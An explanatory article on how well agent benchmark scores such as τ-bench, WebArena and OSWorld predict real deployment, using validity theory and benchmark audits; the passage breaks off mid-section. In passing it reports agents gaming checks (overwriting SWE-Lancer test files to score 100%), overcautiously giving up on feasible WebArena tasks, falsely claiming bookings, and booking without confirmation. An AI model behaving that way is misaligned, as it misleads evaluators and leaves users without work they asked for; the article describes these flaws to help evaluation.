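# Choosing an agent benchmark that predicts performance in a given deployment

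## Agent benchmarks and the work they stand in for

An AI agent is an AI system that completes tasks in software step by step. At each step it clicks, types or calls a tool, then reads the result to choose what to do next. Vendors sell agents that use websites, operate desktop programs or answer customers, and an organisation choosing among them often starts with their scores on public benchmarks. An agent benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks, an environment to do them in and a rule for scoring the results. The usual score is the success rate, the share of tasks completed according to the scoring rule.

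Those tasks stand in for work that people want done outside the benchmark. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that it is still unclear how benchmark performance carries over to real jobs, and compares 43 agent benchmarks with the occupations of the US labour market. How well a result carries over depends a good deal on details such as what the agent could see, who played the customer and exactly what the scoring program checked. Following one task from start to finish shows most of the parts of a benchmark.

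### One task from instruction to grade

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for a fictional airline. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and a written policy covers baggage, payment and refunds. The agent has 13 tools for looking up records, changing them or transferring the customer to a human. A language model, called a simulated user, plays the customers.

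In one task, the simulated user plays Mia Li, who wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on 20 May. She wants an economy flight that leaves no earlier than 11 a.m., direct if possible and with one stop if not, and she wants the cheapest of the flights that remain. She has three bags and does not want insurance. She would like to pay with two travel certificates, but if the airline accepts only one, she prefers to use the larger and put the rest on a card ending in 7447. The agent never sees these instructions, and she tells it only what it asks for.

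The agent starts with the policy and the list of tools. It asks for her user ID and trip details, then calls a tool that returns her profile, which lists gold membership, certificates for $100 and $250, and two credit cards. A search for direct flights returns two, leaving at 1 and 6 in the morning, and she turns both down. A search for one-stop routes returns four. Two leave late enough, and she chooses the cheaper of those, at $255. The policy gives gold members in economy three free bags, but the booking tool does not enforce this rule, so the agent has to apply it. The policy also allows only one certificate per reservation, so the agent proposes using the $250 certificate and charging the remaining $5 to a credit card. It asks her to confirm, and when she does, it calls the booking tool. The simulated user then writes a marker that ends the conversation.

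The grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the task was done. Here it is a program that compares the airline's database, as the agent left it, with the database as it would stand after the correct booking. The correct booking has those two flights, that passenger, $250 and $5 paid from those two sources, and three bags at no charge. The two databases match, so the task scores 1. Any difference would have scored 0. If a task also requires giving the customer a fact, such as the size of a refund, the grader searches the agent's messages for it too, and both checks must pass. Mia Li's instructions are so detailed because leaving out the payment method, for example, could have made several different databases correct. Yao and colleagues reworked each instruction until they were certain that only one outcome was possible.

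It makes sense to grade the database rather than the agent's own account, because an agent may say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses this kind of example and defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists. However, grading the database ignores most of the conversation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still score 1 if it broke the airline's policy by booking without waiting for the customer to confirm.

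### Model, scaffold and system

The language model being tested only wrote text. Other software, called the scaffold, gave it the policy, turned its text into tool calls, ran them, returned the results and recorded the conversation. Yao and colleagues used a simple scaffold, with the policy as standing instructions, the tools, and a limit of 30 actions per task. Other scaffolds add memory, a browser, or points at which a person must approve a step.

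Sources use different terms for the software around a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. Anthropic uses "agent harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably, while *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the harness and the scaffold as separate parts. The distinction matters little to a buyer. An organisation deploys a system, which consists of one model and one scaffold. The benchmark score also measures the whole system, since a model cannot carry out a task such as making a booking without the software around it.

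### Websites, desktops and customer service

An agent tested on a real shop's or airline's system would place real orders, so benchmark designers usually build a sandbox, a self-contained copy of a website, application or company system. Three early benchmarks set the pattern for the families of benchmarks available to buyers today.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses self-hosted versions of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and the back office of a web store, along with a map and an offline Wikipedia. The sites run open-source software and are mostly filled with content from real sites; the shop has about 90,000 products. *WebArena* avoids live websites because they change without warning and block automated visitors, so two systems tested at different times would not face the same test. Its copies can be reset to a fixed starting state.

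The agent sees the current page's address and content, along with its open tabs. The content can be a screenshot, the page's underlying code, or an accessibility tree, which is a compact outline of the buttons, links and text on the page. The agent is already logged in and can click, type, scroll, switch tabs and open addresses. It gets one instruction and works alone, with no other party to talk to. The 812 tasks, built from 241 templates, include finding out when the user last bought shampoo and posting a question about whether you need a car in New York. When the task is to answer a question, the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, sometimes using a language model to allow for different wording. When the task is to change a site, a program checks for the change, for instance that the post is in the right forum.

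WebArena gave an early demonstration of how much a scaffold can matter. Some of its tasks are impossible, and the agent is supposed to report that. The standing instructions told the agent to stop if it believed a task could not be done, and OpenAI's GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. When Zhou and colleagues removed that instruction, the same model's overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, the best result they obtained. Computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of the tasks.

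*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends testing from the browser to the whole computer. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that the tester can reset and that keeps the agent from doing lasting damage to the real one. The tasks use ordinary applications, including a browser, an email program, an image editor and an office suite. The agent, again working alone, sees a screenshot of the desktop, an accessibility tree, or both. It acts through raw mouse and keyboard commands, down to the coordinates of a click, and can also wait or declare the task finished or infeasible.

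Xie and colleagues drew OSWorld's tasks from forums, tutorials, how-to sites and video tips. They found too few online examples of work across several applications, so they relied on brainstorming for those 101 tasks. Many tasks begin partway through a job, with files already open. Once the agent stops, a script fetches the relevant file or setting from the machine and inspects it. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script reads the browser's cookie store. Desktop work is so varied that the 369 tasks needed 134 different checking functions. The tasks are also short. People new to the software took a median of about 112 seconds, and the agents had at most 15 steps. The project's site, *OSWorld*, announced a repaired version in July 2025 and OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026.

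τ-bench, the source of Mia Li's flight, is a transactional benchmark, one in which the agent changes records such as bookings, orders or refunds under a policy, usually while talking to a customer. Besides 50 airline tasks it has 115 from an invented retailer, where customers cancel, change, return or exchange orders. The agent sees no screen at all, only the policy, the customer's messages and whatever the tools return, and each of its actions is either a message or a tool call. The simulated user is the other party, and may need handling. One retail rule allows a single exchange per order, so an agent that swaps the customer's keyboard before dealing with the thermostat has already failed. A later telecom version, as *J-tau* (2026) describes it, gives the simulated user tools too, and the agent has to talk the customer through repairing a phone connection.

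The retail and airline halves of τ-bench test somewhat different things. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the instructions given to OpenAI's GPT-4o, its success rate fell from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks and from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. The small drop in retail suggests that common sense was enough for most of the retail tasks the model could do. A company with unusual refund rules would therefore learn more from the airline half, even if it is a retailer.

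### The tasks a deployment receives

A deployment's task distribution is the kinds of task it receives and how often each occurs. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) treats each task as a draw from a population of tasks, and notes that the agent's result can vary even when the same task comes up twice.

The proportions of different kinds of task in a benchmark matter because agents do some kinds much better than others. In the original OSWorld tests, GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree succeeded on 12.24% of tasks overall. It succeeded on 25.64% of those with the browser, media player and email program, but on only 3.58% of those with office documents. The overall figure would have badly misled an office that wanted spreadsheets done. Human testers scored between about 70% and 75% in every category, so a manager's experience of staff, who are usually either good with computers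 or not, is a poor guide to how an agent's performance will vary between tasks.

Suppose a travel company that packages other firms' flights and hotels is considering buying an agent. Of the tasks it would hand over, 60% are bookings and refunds made through the company's internal tools. Another 25% are changes on suppliers' live websites, such as moving a guest's nights on a hotel's own booking page. The remaining 15% are long reconciliations in desktop software, where the agent would match suppliers' invoices against the company's records across many files until the totals agree. These percentages are shares of the number of tasks, and the shares of hours or money would be different, since one reconciliation may take longer than a morning's refunds.

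The bookings, supplier sites and reconciliations resemble the transactional, web and desktop benchmark families respectively, but each differs from the benchmark tasks. The company's customers are people rather than simulated users, the suppliers' sites are live while WebArena's are copies, and a reconciliation is far longer than a two-minute desktop task.

### Three questions a buyer may have

The travel company could want a benchmark score to predict any of several outcomes, which are easy to confuse. A score may have predictive validity, the ability to forecast a later outcome that someone cares about, for one of them but not the others.

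The travel company may want to know which system is best, which requires only a ranking. A benchmark whose tasks are much easier than the company's own could overstate what every candidate can do and still rank them correctly. However, Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, found that close ranks on public leaderboards often do not support naming a winner between two systems. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks that compare models inside one reference scaffold from those that compare complete systems. The second kind is more relevant to the travel company because it would be buying a complete system.

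A company may want to know how often an agent will succeed, because that determines how many people it needs to catch and repair the failures. For this purpose, the agent's score matters as well as its rank. Consistency matters too, and an average score doesn't show it. Yao and colleagues measured consistency with pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. The agent must therefore have succeeded nearly always on some tasks and seldom on others, so the success rate a company sees will depend on how many of each it receives.

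Finally, it may want to know how badly the agent can fail. Suppose two systems fail the same five of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. One hands each customer to a human without making the change, while the other cancels the wrong reservations. Both have a success rate of 90%, because the grader scores every failure as zero. The sandbox also makes severity harder to judge, because a wrong cancellation there affects no real customer and is erased at the next reset.

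## What it means for a score to predict deployment performance

The travel company wants to use a public leaderboard score to predict how well an agent will handle its own bookings and refunds. Psychologists faced the same problem with school and employment tests, and much of the vocabulary comes from a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On that view, validity is a property of the inferences drawn from a τ-bench score rather than of τ-bench itself. A score may be good evidence that one system follows airline rules better than another, but poor evidence that the system will settle 60% of the travel company's refunds. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI, where the people who run a benchmark are often not the people who draw conclusions from it.

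### Construct, external and predictive validity

A construct is an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence in people or reasoning ability in a model. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its intended construct. Because the evidence for it has to be indirect, Cronbach and Meehl proposed a "nomological network", a map of how the construct should relate to other constructs and to observable things, and then checking whether the scores fit the map. Scores on a test of how well agents follow policies, for example, should agree with scores on other tests of policy-following, and should not simply track how much text a model can read at once. Salaudeen and colleagues call such maps a missing piece in AI evaluation.

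External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for users, tasks, organisations or versions of a system other than those studied. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) separates it from internal validity, which concerns whether AI caused the measured difference. An experiment can establish whether AI caused the difference without showing whether the result would hold in another company.

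Predictive validity requires a criterion, the real outcome someone wants to forecast. The travel company's criterion might be the share of refunds an agent settles correctly in its first three months. To measure predictive validity, a researcher would collect benchmark scores for several systems, later record how those systems perform in deployment, and correlate the two.

Writers use the term "external validity" differently. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents the psychologist Samuel Messick's list of six aspects of validity. In that list, "external" refers to how well a score predicts outside criteria, and "generalizability" covers what most AI papers call external validity.

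A test can be valid for a practical use even when nobody agrees on what it measures. Lissitz and Samuelsen, two specialists in educational measurement, argued this in 2007, and Salaudeen and colleagues follow them. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predict scores on textbook linear algebra, a teacher can use them for that purpose without deciding whether they reflect reasoning or pattern recognition. Similarly, the travel company only needs to know whether the systems that score well go on to settle refunds well, not whether they "understand" fare rules.

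Forecasting evidence of this kind is scarce. Salaudeen and colleagues examined GPQA, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, and found no evidence of predictive validity because nobody had checked its scores against later performance. Without outcome data, a buyer has to infer deployment performance from how closely the test resembles the deployment.

### Five premises

That argument has five premises:

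1. The grader records real success. When it marks a booking as done, the booking is correct.
2. The tasks resemble the deployment's, both in kind and in how often each kind occurs.
3. The environment and the users behave as they will in use. Pages load, change and fail as real ones do, and customers are as vague or impatient as real customers.
4. The tested system is the deployed one, with the same model and the same scaffold.
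5. The scored outcome is the one the organisation values.

Each can fail while the others hold. A grader may correctly find that the right reservation is in the database, while the travel company cares more about whether the customer had to call afterwards. An agent may have got its score on tasks just like the company's, but with a scaffold that the vendor does not sell.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a model of how such faults combine. Validity shrinks by multiplication at each stage of an evaluation, so a test that loses 30% of its valid signal in its tasks, 20% in its simulated users and 25% in its grading keeps at most 42% of it. Caban presents the model as a heuristic rather than a theorem, but it illustrates how several tolerable weaknesses can together produce a bad forecast. The model does not account for the direction of errors. A lenient grader raises scores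 and a broken test site lowers them, so a benchmark with both faults may give a roughly accurate score by accident.

### Whether the grader records real success

Similar tasks and realistic customers do not help much if the grader is wrong. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used agent benchmarks, including WebArena, OSWorld and τ-bench. They wrote a checklist based on earlier reports of faults and their own experience, applied it to each benchmark, and ran experiments to measure how much each suspected fault could change a score.

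The checklist separates outcome validity, the premise about the grader, from task validity, which requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill under test. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting of results.

The best-known example comes from τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that allows none, and the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that sends only empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o at 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks have this weakness.

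The flaw could add at most 38% to a score, and a real product will usually gain much less. A system that reads the policy and correctly declines the request has earned its point. The unearned points go to systems that fail to act for some other reason, such as crashing or giving up. The flaw therefore favours systems that often fail to act over those that attempt the task, so it can change how systems rank as well as their scores.

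WebArena's graders also inflated scores, by 1.4% to 5.2%. Some accepted a correct answer surrounded by irrelevant text, and a language model acting as grader accepted an empty reply on tasks that had no answer. OSWorld's scores were instead too low, because some of its browser tasks depended on live websites that had since changed. By the time of the audit, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken, which lowered the leading openly available agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. A repaired version of OSWorld came out in July 2025, the same month as the audit, so the 28-point figure applies to older scores.

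Grading errors have also reordered leaderboards. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix bugs in real software and are graded by tests that can pass incorrect fixes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, as a result, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect. They also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the test files.

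Benchmark makers can often fix grading errors once they look for them. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. For one type of attack, its grader searched the database log for a particular command without checking that the command had run, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to find the error and corrected it.

When a language model or a person does the grading, the obvious check is to have someone else grade the same cases. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 gave no agreement figure that corrects for the matches two raters would reach by guessing. Caban picked papers to cover known problems, so the proportion across the field may differ. A grading program avoids disagreement because it returns the same verdict every time, but that verdict can still be wrong.

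### Ranking systems by how well their ranks hold up

Another approach is to measure directly whether a ranking holds under new conditions. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes that leaderboards rank systems by predictive validity instead of average score. It defines predictive validity as the correlation between systems' rankings on the leaderboard's own tasks and their rankings on tasks outside it. This is narrower than the psychologists' meaning, because the scores are compared with results on another test, not with an outcome at work. The paper's examples come from AssetOpsBench, an IBM-led benchmark in which agents answer questions about the sensors, faults and repair orders of industrial equipment such as chillers.

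They propose testing a ranking under three kinds of shift. The mildest tests it on a random portion of the benchmark's tasks that was held back. They consider passing this test very weak evidence for a ranking, but failing it a serious problem. The moderate shift ranks systems on some types of equipment, such as chillers, and tests the ranking on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The strongest keeps the underlying task but rewords the request, renames the machine, changes the dates or adds irrelevant detail.

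A correlation describes a whole leaderboard and not any one system on it, so they also sketch a score for single systems:

PV = α × (average score) − β × (variation in the system's rank across the shifts) − γ × (spread of its scores across tasks)

Under this score, a consistent system could rank above an erratic one that has a slightly higher average. The weights α, β and γ have not yet been set, and the score's ability to predict performance has not been tested.

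The proposal comes with conditions under which they would publish it as refuted. The main one is a rank correlation of at least 0.85 between the leaderboard and the new tasks under at least two of the three shifts. Ordinary rankings would then transfer well enough to make the worry moot. They would also give up the position if, for example, the leaderboard's top three systems nearly always stayed in the top five on new tasks. The 0.85 threshold is demanding. With normally distributed scores, it means that two systems chosen at random keep their order about 83% of the time. A correlation of 0.8 would count in favour of the position, even though many buyers would be glad of a leaderboard that good.

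Some of the supporting evidence concerns how high systems score more than how they rank. In PHMForge, a related benchmark of equipment prognosis, the pass rate was 84.1% on tasks about bearings and 42.7% on tasks about motors. Rewriting requests in the loose style of a machine operator cut the pass rate from 80.6% to 48.6%. We cannot tell from these results whether a rival system's pass rate would have dropped as far. The evidence about ranks comes mainly from one contest.

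### The 149-team contest

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for which 149 teams registered, though far fewer produced anything the organisers could compare. Every team had to use the same language model, Llama 3 70B, and could change only a limited part of the software around it. Teams edited the instructions that turn a request into a plan in the planning track, and the code that carries out a plan in the execution track.

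During the contest, teams could submit repeatedly against 11 tasks. They never saw the tasks but received scores and some diagnostic feedback. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry in each track on 11 hidden tasks.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Average hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Rank correlation, public with hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
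| 95% confidence interval | 0.36 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

In the execution track, one team's score fell from 72.73 on the public tasks to 45.45 on the hidden ones, while two other teams' scores rose from 45.45 to 63.64.

I calculated the confidence intervals in the table with Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation. It converts a correlation ρ into z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n entries. For planning, z is 0.85 and the standard error is 1/√17, or 0.24. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range of 0.37 to 1.32, which converts back to correlations of 0.36 to 0.87. For execution, z is −0.13 and the standard error is 0.32, so z ranges from −0.75 to 0.49 and the correlation from −0.64 to 0.45. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues get the same execution interval by resampling the data.

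The planning interval excludes zero, so the public ranking carried some information. It also just includes 0.85, so the data cannot rule out that planning ranks transfer well enough to defeat the proposal. An appendix to the retrospective reports a planning correlation of 0.62 with a p-value of 0.04. That p-value is more consistent with the 11 teams that completed both tracks than with 20 entries. With 11 teams, the interval would run from 0.03 to 0.89.

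The execution interval lies well below 0.85, but it ranges from a strong reversal to a moderate positive relationship. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that public execution scores carried no signal about hidden performance, but 13 entries are too few to establish that. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues treat the same result as only suggestive. They ran no new controlled experiments and call the existing evidence for their position "too thin to confirm" it.

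Even a perfect correlation between public and hidden scores would not have answered a question like the travel company's, because the hidden tasks are also a test rather than a deployment. The retrospective describes the hidden tasks as coming from unseen classes of equipment, but most of those it lists concern the same chillers as the public ones. For example, one public task is to retrieve the data record of Chiller 6, and its hidden counterpart is to retrieve that of Chiller 3. The grader, the simulated plant, the system and the definition of success all stayed the same. The hidden tasks therefore test only one of the five premises, the one about task resemblance, and only slightly. No plant operator used the agents, and Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data connecting their rankings to outcomes such as false alarms, incidents or how often operators override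 the agent.

### Why order survives better than level

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found much higher rank correlations in a larger body of results, covering eight agent benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The study was about saving money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks. For each benchmark, Ndzomga chose a subset of tasks, used some of the agents to fit a formula relating subset results to full scores, and then used that formula to predict the remaining agents' full scores.

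In the easiest test of the predictions, Ndzomga left out one agent at a time. Harder tests left out every agent that used a particular scaffold, or a random fifth of all the agents. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in every test. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain, fell from 0.90 with one agent left out to 0.65 with unfamiliar scaffolds and 0.54 with random fifths. On one web benchmark, the rank correlation with unfamiliar scaffolds stayed above 0.90, but R² was negative, which means that guessing the average score for every agent would have been more accurate.

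A benchmark can rank systems correctly and still be wrong about how well each will perform in deployment. Suppose three systems score 80%, 70% and 60% on a benchmark, and 50%, 40% and 30% in use. The order is exactly right, but each benchmark score is 30 points too high as a forecast, and R² is −12.5. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, does not change the order. Harder tasks, slower websites and a stricter grader often change all candidates' scores in roughly this way.

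Systems do not always rank in the same order in deployment as they do on a benchmark. The order changes when the difference in conditions hurts some systems more than others. One example is the unearned points τ-bench gives agents for doing nothing. Another would be a scaffold that its developer has tuned to one benchmark's websites.

Ndzomga's figures are also favourable because they use the task-selection method that worked best on each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods, the rank correlations were 0.85 to 0.91 and R² fell from 0.74 to 0.46. Some of that fall may be noise, because most of the benchmarks had fewer than 40 agents and a random fifth of them can be as few as three. More importantly, the full score that Ndzomga predicted includes the tasks used to predict it. The study is good evidence that agents' rankings hold up better than their scores within a benchmark. It doesn't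 show whether rankings also hold up on a different benchmark, and nobody in the study deployed an agent.

The travel company therefore has reason to rely more on a leaderboard's order than on its percentages. It can use the ranking to choose which agents to test in a trial, but it should not use the success rate to decide how many staff to keep for fixing failed refunds.

### Narrow fields and short tests

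A correlation depends on how much the candidates differ as well as on how good the test is, so rank correlations above 0.90 in one study and about zero in part of another are less contradictory than they look. If a university admits only applicants with high test scores, those scores will hardly predict grades among its students, even if they would have predicted grades well across all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction, and Salaudeen and colleagues list it among the risks to criterion validity, which includes predictive validity.

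The contest had a narrow field, because every team used the same model. It also had short tests. If an agent has an even chance on each of 11 pass-or-fail tasks, luck alone gives its score a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/11), or about 15 percentage points. When two tests measure exactly the same ability with the same amount of luck, the expected correlation between them is

V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the candidates' true success rates and N is the variance due to luck. Suppose the true rates in the execution track had a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected correlation would then be 25/(25 + 225), or 0.10, and with 13 entries a result of −0.13 would be quite ordinary. Had the true rates varied by 20 points, the expected correlation would have been 400/(400 + 225), or 0.64. So the execution result could have come about even if the public and hidden tasks called for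 identical skills.

The planning track shows how poorly 11 tasks distinguish between entries. An entry that was essentially the organisers' starter template tied for first place on the public leaderboard, at 72.73%, with an entry whose prompt was about twelve times as long. On the hidden tasks, the longer prompt scored 63.64% and the template 54.55%, a difference of one task.

Ndzomga's agents, by contrast, ranged from weak to strong and used many different models, and most of the benchmarks had at least 50 tasks. Even a mediocre benchmark will rank agents reasonably well when their abilities vary that widely.

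A buyer such as the travel company usually chooses from a shortlist of three or four strong systems. A correlation measured across the whole leaderboard, which includes much weaker systems, overstates how well the benchmark can separate the shortlisted ones. On a test the size of τ-bench's airline half, with 50 tasks, a system with a true success rate of 70% will routinely score 6 or 7 points too high or too low if it gets one attempt at each task, so a 4-point lead should not decide a contract.

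### How a public test loses its validity

A benchmark tends to lose some of its predictive validity once developers care about the score. They can train a model on similar tasks, adjust the scaffold to suit the benchmark's websites, or try many versions and publish the best result. Each of these raises the score by more than it raises performance elsewhere. Salaudeen and colleagues compare this to teaching to the test. It distorts rankings as well as absolute scores, because some developers put far more work into a given benchmark than others do, so the scores partly measure that effort.

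Publishing only the best of many attempts can inflate a score by itself. A team that submits thirty slightly different entries and keeps the top scorer has selected partly for luck, which will not repeat on new tasks. The contest allowed up to 50 attempts per team, and average planning scores fell by 11.3 points from the public tasks to the hidden ones. Some of that drop may have come from the hidden tasks being harder. Average execution scores fell by only 1.4 points under the same rules, so the size of the effect is hard to predict. The contestants also could not read the tasks they were scored on, whereas a developer preparing for WebArena or τ-bench can read every task and the code that grades it.

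Benchmark scores can also become less predictive as systems improve. When more systems complete nearly all the tasks, their scores bunch together near the top, and this narrower range weakens the correlation with deployment performance. Ndzomga found a similar effect on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where 51 new agents joined the original 50 within three and a half months. The tasks that had best separated the early agents became less useful as stronger agents arrived, and they lost their usefulness faster after a sudden jump in ability than during gradual progress.

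The decay is only partial. Salaudeen and colleagues note that in earlier work on image recognition, methods that raised scores on several shared benchmarks tended to help on new tasks too, despite years of competition over the same test images. A gain on several benchmarks is harder to explain by preparation for any one of them. But a study that correlates scores with outcomes covers only the systems and period it measured. If a vendor cites such a study from a benchmark's first year, the travel company should ask how many of the systems now on sale were developed with that benchmark's tasks available.

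## Comparing a benchmark's tasks with a deployment's tasks

A new benchmark with a reliable grader will still predict performance badly if its tasks are unlike the company's. To compare the two sets of tasks, the travel company needs common categories, because benchmark designers tend to sort tasks by website or application, while companies sort them by department or job. Wang and colleagues sorted the tasks of 43 agent benchmarks into one such set of categories, which the US government uses to describe work.

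### Sorting benchmark tasks by occupation

The categories come from O*NET, a government database of what people do in 1,016 occupations. Wang and colleagues arranged them into two trees based only on human jobs, not on what agents can already do. The domain tree describes the setting of the work. It divides 23 job families, such as business and financial operations, into occupations, such as accountant, and then into single tasks, such as preparing adjusting journal entries. The skill tree describes activities that recur across jobs. It divides four broad categories (taking in information, mental processes, interacting with others and work output) into nine groups and then 41 specific skills. The travel company's refunds would probably fall under office and administrative support in the domain tree, and under both getting information and working with the public in the skill tree.

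OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled the tasks. For each one, it received the instruction and the whole tree written out as a list, and it named every branch the task involved, so one task could have several labels. The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, but some benchmarks have thousands of very similar ones. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled the larger benchmarks in batches of five tasks until further batches added little variety, which left 10,288 tasks to label. GPT-5 found a valid place in the domain tree for 91.2% of them and in the skill tree for 95.5%.

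People then checked a sample of the labels, but the paper describes this check in two different ways. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. In an appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model on 92% of domains and 93% of skills. Either way, up to about one label in ten is doubtful. For example, a task to build a music recommendation system could belong to media or to computing. Errors at that rate hardly affect the size of a category with thousands of tasks, but they could easily double or halve a category that holds a fraction of a percent of the tasks.

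### Heavy on computing, light on management and law

The benchmark tasks were overwhelmingly in computer and mathematical work, mainly programming. That job family accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples, although a language model that classified each occupation's tasks estimated that 88% of managers' work is digital. Legal work is 70% digital and makes up 0.3% of the examples, and architecture and engineering is 71% digital and makes up 0.7%. Even if labelling errors have halved legal work's share of the examples, the true share would be only about 0.6%.

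Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to benchmark designers favouring work that is easy to specify and check. Tests give a program a clear pass or fail, but a management decision may take months to judge.

The national mix of jobs, however, is a poor guide to which tasks a benchmark should cover for a single buyer. A travel company that does not need an agent for legal work is unaffected when a benchmark omits it. Benchmarks' emphasis on programming does affect the company when a vendor cites programming results as evidence of general office ability, or quotes an average over many benchmarks that mostly test programming.

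The benchmarks also concentrate on two of the 41 skills, getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues estimated each skill's share of employment by counting the workers in each occupation and weighting them by how important the skill is to that job. The two skills come to 3.1% and 2.4%, or 5.5% together, although the paper elsewhere gives a total below 5%. These percentages are small because employment is divided among 41 skills. Equal shares would be 2.4% each, so both skills are at least as important as the average one. The problem is that the benchmarks test the other skills so little, especially interacting with others, which is part of most jobs. τ-bench does test interaction, but it is not among the 43 benchmarks, and adding its 165 tasks would hardly have changed the totals.

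### What coverage counts

Wang and colleagues summarise each benchmark by its coverage of the two trees:

coverage = (number of different branches that the benchmark's tasks reach) / (number of branches in the tree)

The published percentages for WebArena, OSWorld and two other benchmarks correspond to whole numbers of job families (out of 23) and skills (out of 41). CRMArena tests work with customer and sales records, and OpenAI's GDPval tests the quality of finished professional work.

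| | Domain coverage | Skill coverage |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 39.1% (9 of 23) | 43.9% (18 of 41) |
| OSWorld | 30.4% (7 of 23) | 46.3% (19 of 41) |
| CRMArena | 30.4% (7 of 23) | 22.0% (9 of 41) |
| GDPval | 47.8% (11 of 23) | 58.5% (24 of 41) |
| All 43 benchmarks | 56.5% (13 of 23) | 85.4% (35 of 41) |

GDPval has only 220 tasks but covers more of the two trees than the other three benchmarks do, so a benchmark with more tasks does not necessarily have more varied ones. Ten job families have no tasks in any of the 43 benchmarks, though some of those families consist mostly of physical work.

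A benchmark covers a branch if it has at least one task in that branch, so a benchmark with 299 programming tasks and one legal task covers law as fully as a benchmark made up entirely of legal tasks. Coverage therefore shows which kinds of work a benchmark omits, but not how much each kind counts towards the score.

High coverage also helps a buyer with narrow needs only to the extent that it includes the buyer's own types of task. TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips, covers two of the 23 job families, but a company that wants an agent to plan trips might still learn more from it than from GDPval.

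### What a shared label leaves out

Two tasks can have the same labels and differ greatly in difficulty. Booking Mia Li's one-way flight and rebooking a wedding party of thirty after an airline cancels would probably get the same domain and many of the same skills, but the rebooking may involve several fare rules, a hotel with its own deadline and guests who want different things. Wang and colleagues distinguish a task's relevance to a kind of work, which a label can establish, from its representativeness, which also requires realistic scope, context and complexity.

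Many benchmark tasks seem to be simplified. By their count, only 8.5% of the tasks involve more than three job families, and 27.0% require just one skill. But 32.6% require four or more skills, so benchmarks do contain some complicated work. Label counts cannot show whether a real employee would face the same complications.

Wang and colleagues also measured complexity more directly, by counting the steps in each task. They identified the steps from records of agents' attempts, grouping individual clicks and commands into meaningful units such as "edit the layout and theme". When a language model compared pairs of tasks at neighbouring levels of complexity, it rated the task with more steps as more complex 82.6% of the time. Agents' success rates fell sharply as the number of steps rose, even in software engineering, where agents did well overall. Outside computing, business and office work,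 few of the tasks had more than six steps.

A success rate for "office work" is therefore an average over tasks of different lengths. If a company's tasks are longer than the benchmark's, agents will probably succeed at them less often than that average. Wang and colleagues suggest setting a target, such as 80% success, and finding the most complex tasks on which agents still reach it. A company can then try to split longer tasks into pieces less complex than those, although the pieces still have to fit together.

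### Reweighting a score

When the benchmark and the company have the same types of task in different proportions, the company can correct for the difference. It takes the agent's success rate on each type and weights it by that type's share of its own work:

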